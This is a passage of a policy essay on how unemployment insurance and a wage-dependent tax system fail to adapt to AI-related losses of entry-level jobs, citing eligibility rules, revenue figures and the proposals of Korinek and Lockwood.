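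Unemployment insurance covers few such people. Each state runs its own program within federal rules. An applicant normally must have earned enough wages in a recent period of about a year. They must also have lost work through no fault of their own and be looking for work.

Suppose a student finishes a computer science degree in California in May 2026, having had no paid work the year before. If she applies for unemployment benefits in June, she gets nothing, however many jobs she has applied for, because the state bases eligibility on her wages from January to December 2025. A friend who graduated two years earlier, took a $72,000 job and lost it in May could receive $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, or up to $11,700 in total. Both may be out of work because employers chose to have AI do the work, but only the friend held a job that the program insures. A paid internship in 2025 might have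 qualified the first graduate for a smaller benefit.

The program also makes layoffs more expensive than a hiring freeze. States generally raise an employer's unemployment tax when its former workers claim benefits. A company that uses AI to replace 50 employees may therefore pay more tax, while a company that leaves 50 entry-level jobs unfilled pays nothing extra. The difference is usually small compared with a salary, but it pushes employers toward leaving jobs unfilled, which the program does not cover.

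This is drift, and the program's funding has drifted for much longer. Employers pay the federal unemployment tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly wages, a limit unchanged since 1983. Legislators tied the equivalent limit for Social Security, the public pension program, to average wages, and it rose from $35,700 in 1983 to $184,500 in 2026. Had the unemployment limit grown at the same rate, it would now be about $36,000. Many states set higher limits for their own unemployment taxes, but California still uses $7,000.

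Lawmakers can extend unemployment insurance to people the usual rules exclude. Denmark lets many new graduates claim benefits if they join an insurance fund soon after finishing their studies. In March 2020 the US Congress created temporary benefits for people the ordinary system left out, including some whose new job had fallen through because of the pandemic. Congress let the program end in September 2021.

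### Whether AI caused the gap

The November report says AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and companies may still be reversing their huge pandemic expansion. The Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) gave a similar mix of causes in February. It dated the decline in office jobs to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, so AI could hardly have started it.

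The estimate also depends on the assumed rate of normal growth. Irwin and Brown's chart compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million there would be if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. If normal annual growth had been about 0.7 percentage points lower after 2019, for any reason, the gap would disappear.

The evidence for young workers is a little stronger. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the wider economy. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports data suggesting that AI has made the job market as hard for some recent graduates, especially in computer science, as a major recession would. Anthropic's research, summarized in McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization*, also found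 slower hiring of young people into some jobs exposed to AI, but little effect on overall unemployment.

However, many graduates already had trouble finding jobs that required a degree before ChatGPT. The Washington Times (2026) reports an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, which found that a year after graduating, half of those who earned bachelor's degrees between 2012 and 2021 were in jobs that did not require one. People may now be blaming AI for part of this older problem.

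Unemployment insurance doesn't cover graduates whom nobody hires, whether the cause is interest rates or software. The cause matters more for deciding how long help should last, since a temporary slump would justify temporary benefits like those of 2020.

Some economists would rather create jobs than extend benefits. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that plentiful jobs, unlike cash payments, let workers demand better pay and conditions. That advantage is larger if citizens' influence over their government also depends on others needing their work.

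### A tax system that depends on wages

Sperling's plan assumes that the government can collect those gains. According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income taxes supplied 49% of federal revenue in 2024, payroll taxes 35% and corporate income taxes 11%. Wages make up roughly two thirds of the income reported on tax returns, so, counting payroll taxes, about two thirds of federal revenue comes from labor. In the European Union, labor supplies about half of all tax revenue.

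Suppose an American company pays an analyst $80,000 a year. Payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare, the health program for older people, come to about $12,200, including the employer's half. A single analyst with no other income also owes about $8,800 in federal income tax, so the government collects about $21,000. If the company replaces the analyst with AI services that cost $30,000, it saves about $56,000, including its half of the payroll taxes. It pays 21% tax on that extra profit, or about $11,800. The AI supplier and the company's shareholders may also pay some tax, but competition may force the company to cut its prices, which would shrink the profit. Federal revenue would probably fall even if Congress left tax rates unchanged.

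The effect on tax revenue is still small. If all 1.5 million missing jobs had paid $80,000 and the people who would have held them now paid no tax, the government would lose about $31 billion a year, or 0.6% of its revenue. The real loss is smaller because many of these people have found other work. The gap in unemployment insurance already affects people, while drift in the tax system is still a forecast.

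In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood describe how taxes could change if that forecast came true. In their first stage, AI replaces much human labor but people still do most of the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood would have governments rely mainly on consumption taxes at this stage, such as the value-added tax that most countries already have. In a later stage, autonomous AI systems would produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, perhaps by buying energy and chips to expand. People's consumption would then be too small a tax base, and governments would need to tax the AI systems.

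Korinek and Lockwood compare this second tax to harvesting a resource that grows, such as fish. A government that takes too much early leaves less to grow, and so less to tax later. The best rate depends on how much more people value income today than income in the future.

A common objection to consumption taxes is that they take a larger share of income from poor households, which spend most of what they earn. A government could return some of the revenue as equal payments to everyone, but people without wages would then depend on those payments to buy anything. The United States has no national value-added tax, so Congress would have to create one against opposition from retailers and shoppers.

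AI is also hard to define for tax purposes, since almost every modern program contains some. If one country taxes the computing power that businesses use, companies may run their models in another. An early tax could also slow the use of AI in medicine or science, where it mostly helps people. Uncertainty about whether AI caused the missing jobs strengthens this objection, because a government could tax AI for job losses that interest rates had caused.

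Congress could prepare without deciding who is right, for example by passing a tax that takes effect only if labor's share of national income stays below a set level for several years. Voters might still press politicians to suspend the tax, as they have with automatic pension cuts.

### Who can force a change

These institutions have adapted at very different speeds.

| Institution | What has changed | What is stuck | Who gains if the rules stay the same |
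|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Penalties for false citations, and early rulings on training and chatbots | National rules on AI evidence | Parties that offer AI output without an expert |
| Parliaments and public offices | Staff use of AI | Common rules for that use, and protection against floods of submissions | Groups that can send the most submissions |
| Unemployment insurance | Almost nothing since the temporary benefits of 2020 | Eligibility and the $7,000 limit | Employers, who would pay for wider coverage |
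| Taxes | Almost nothing | The dependence on wages | Companies that replace employees with AI |

Change has been fastest where one person can start it. Anyone can file a lawsuit, and a judge then has to decide it. A parliamentary employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone. By contrast, an unemployment officer can't approve benefits for new graduates who have applied for jobs but haven't earned the required wages. Covering them would take a new law from Congress or their state.

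When many actors can veto changes to a program and officials have little discretion in running it, Hacker's scheme predicts drift, which fits unemployment insurance in most years. Mahoney and Thelen's scheme predicts layering under the same conditions, which fits only the emergency benefits of 2020. Congress added to the program when millions of people lost their jobs within a few weeks, but slower hiring doesn't cause such sudden mass job losses.

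Graduates also lack the leverage that lawsuits gave injured workers before workers' compensation. Someone no company has hired has nobody to sue, no union and no workplace where they can meet others in the same position. Graduates can vote, but young Americans vote less often than older ones.

Tax drift may get attention sooner because the government loses money. A finance ministry notices falling revenue within months and has a strong reason to replace it. If it does so by taxing AI companies' profits, it will have less reason to care whether the graduate ever gets a job.
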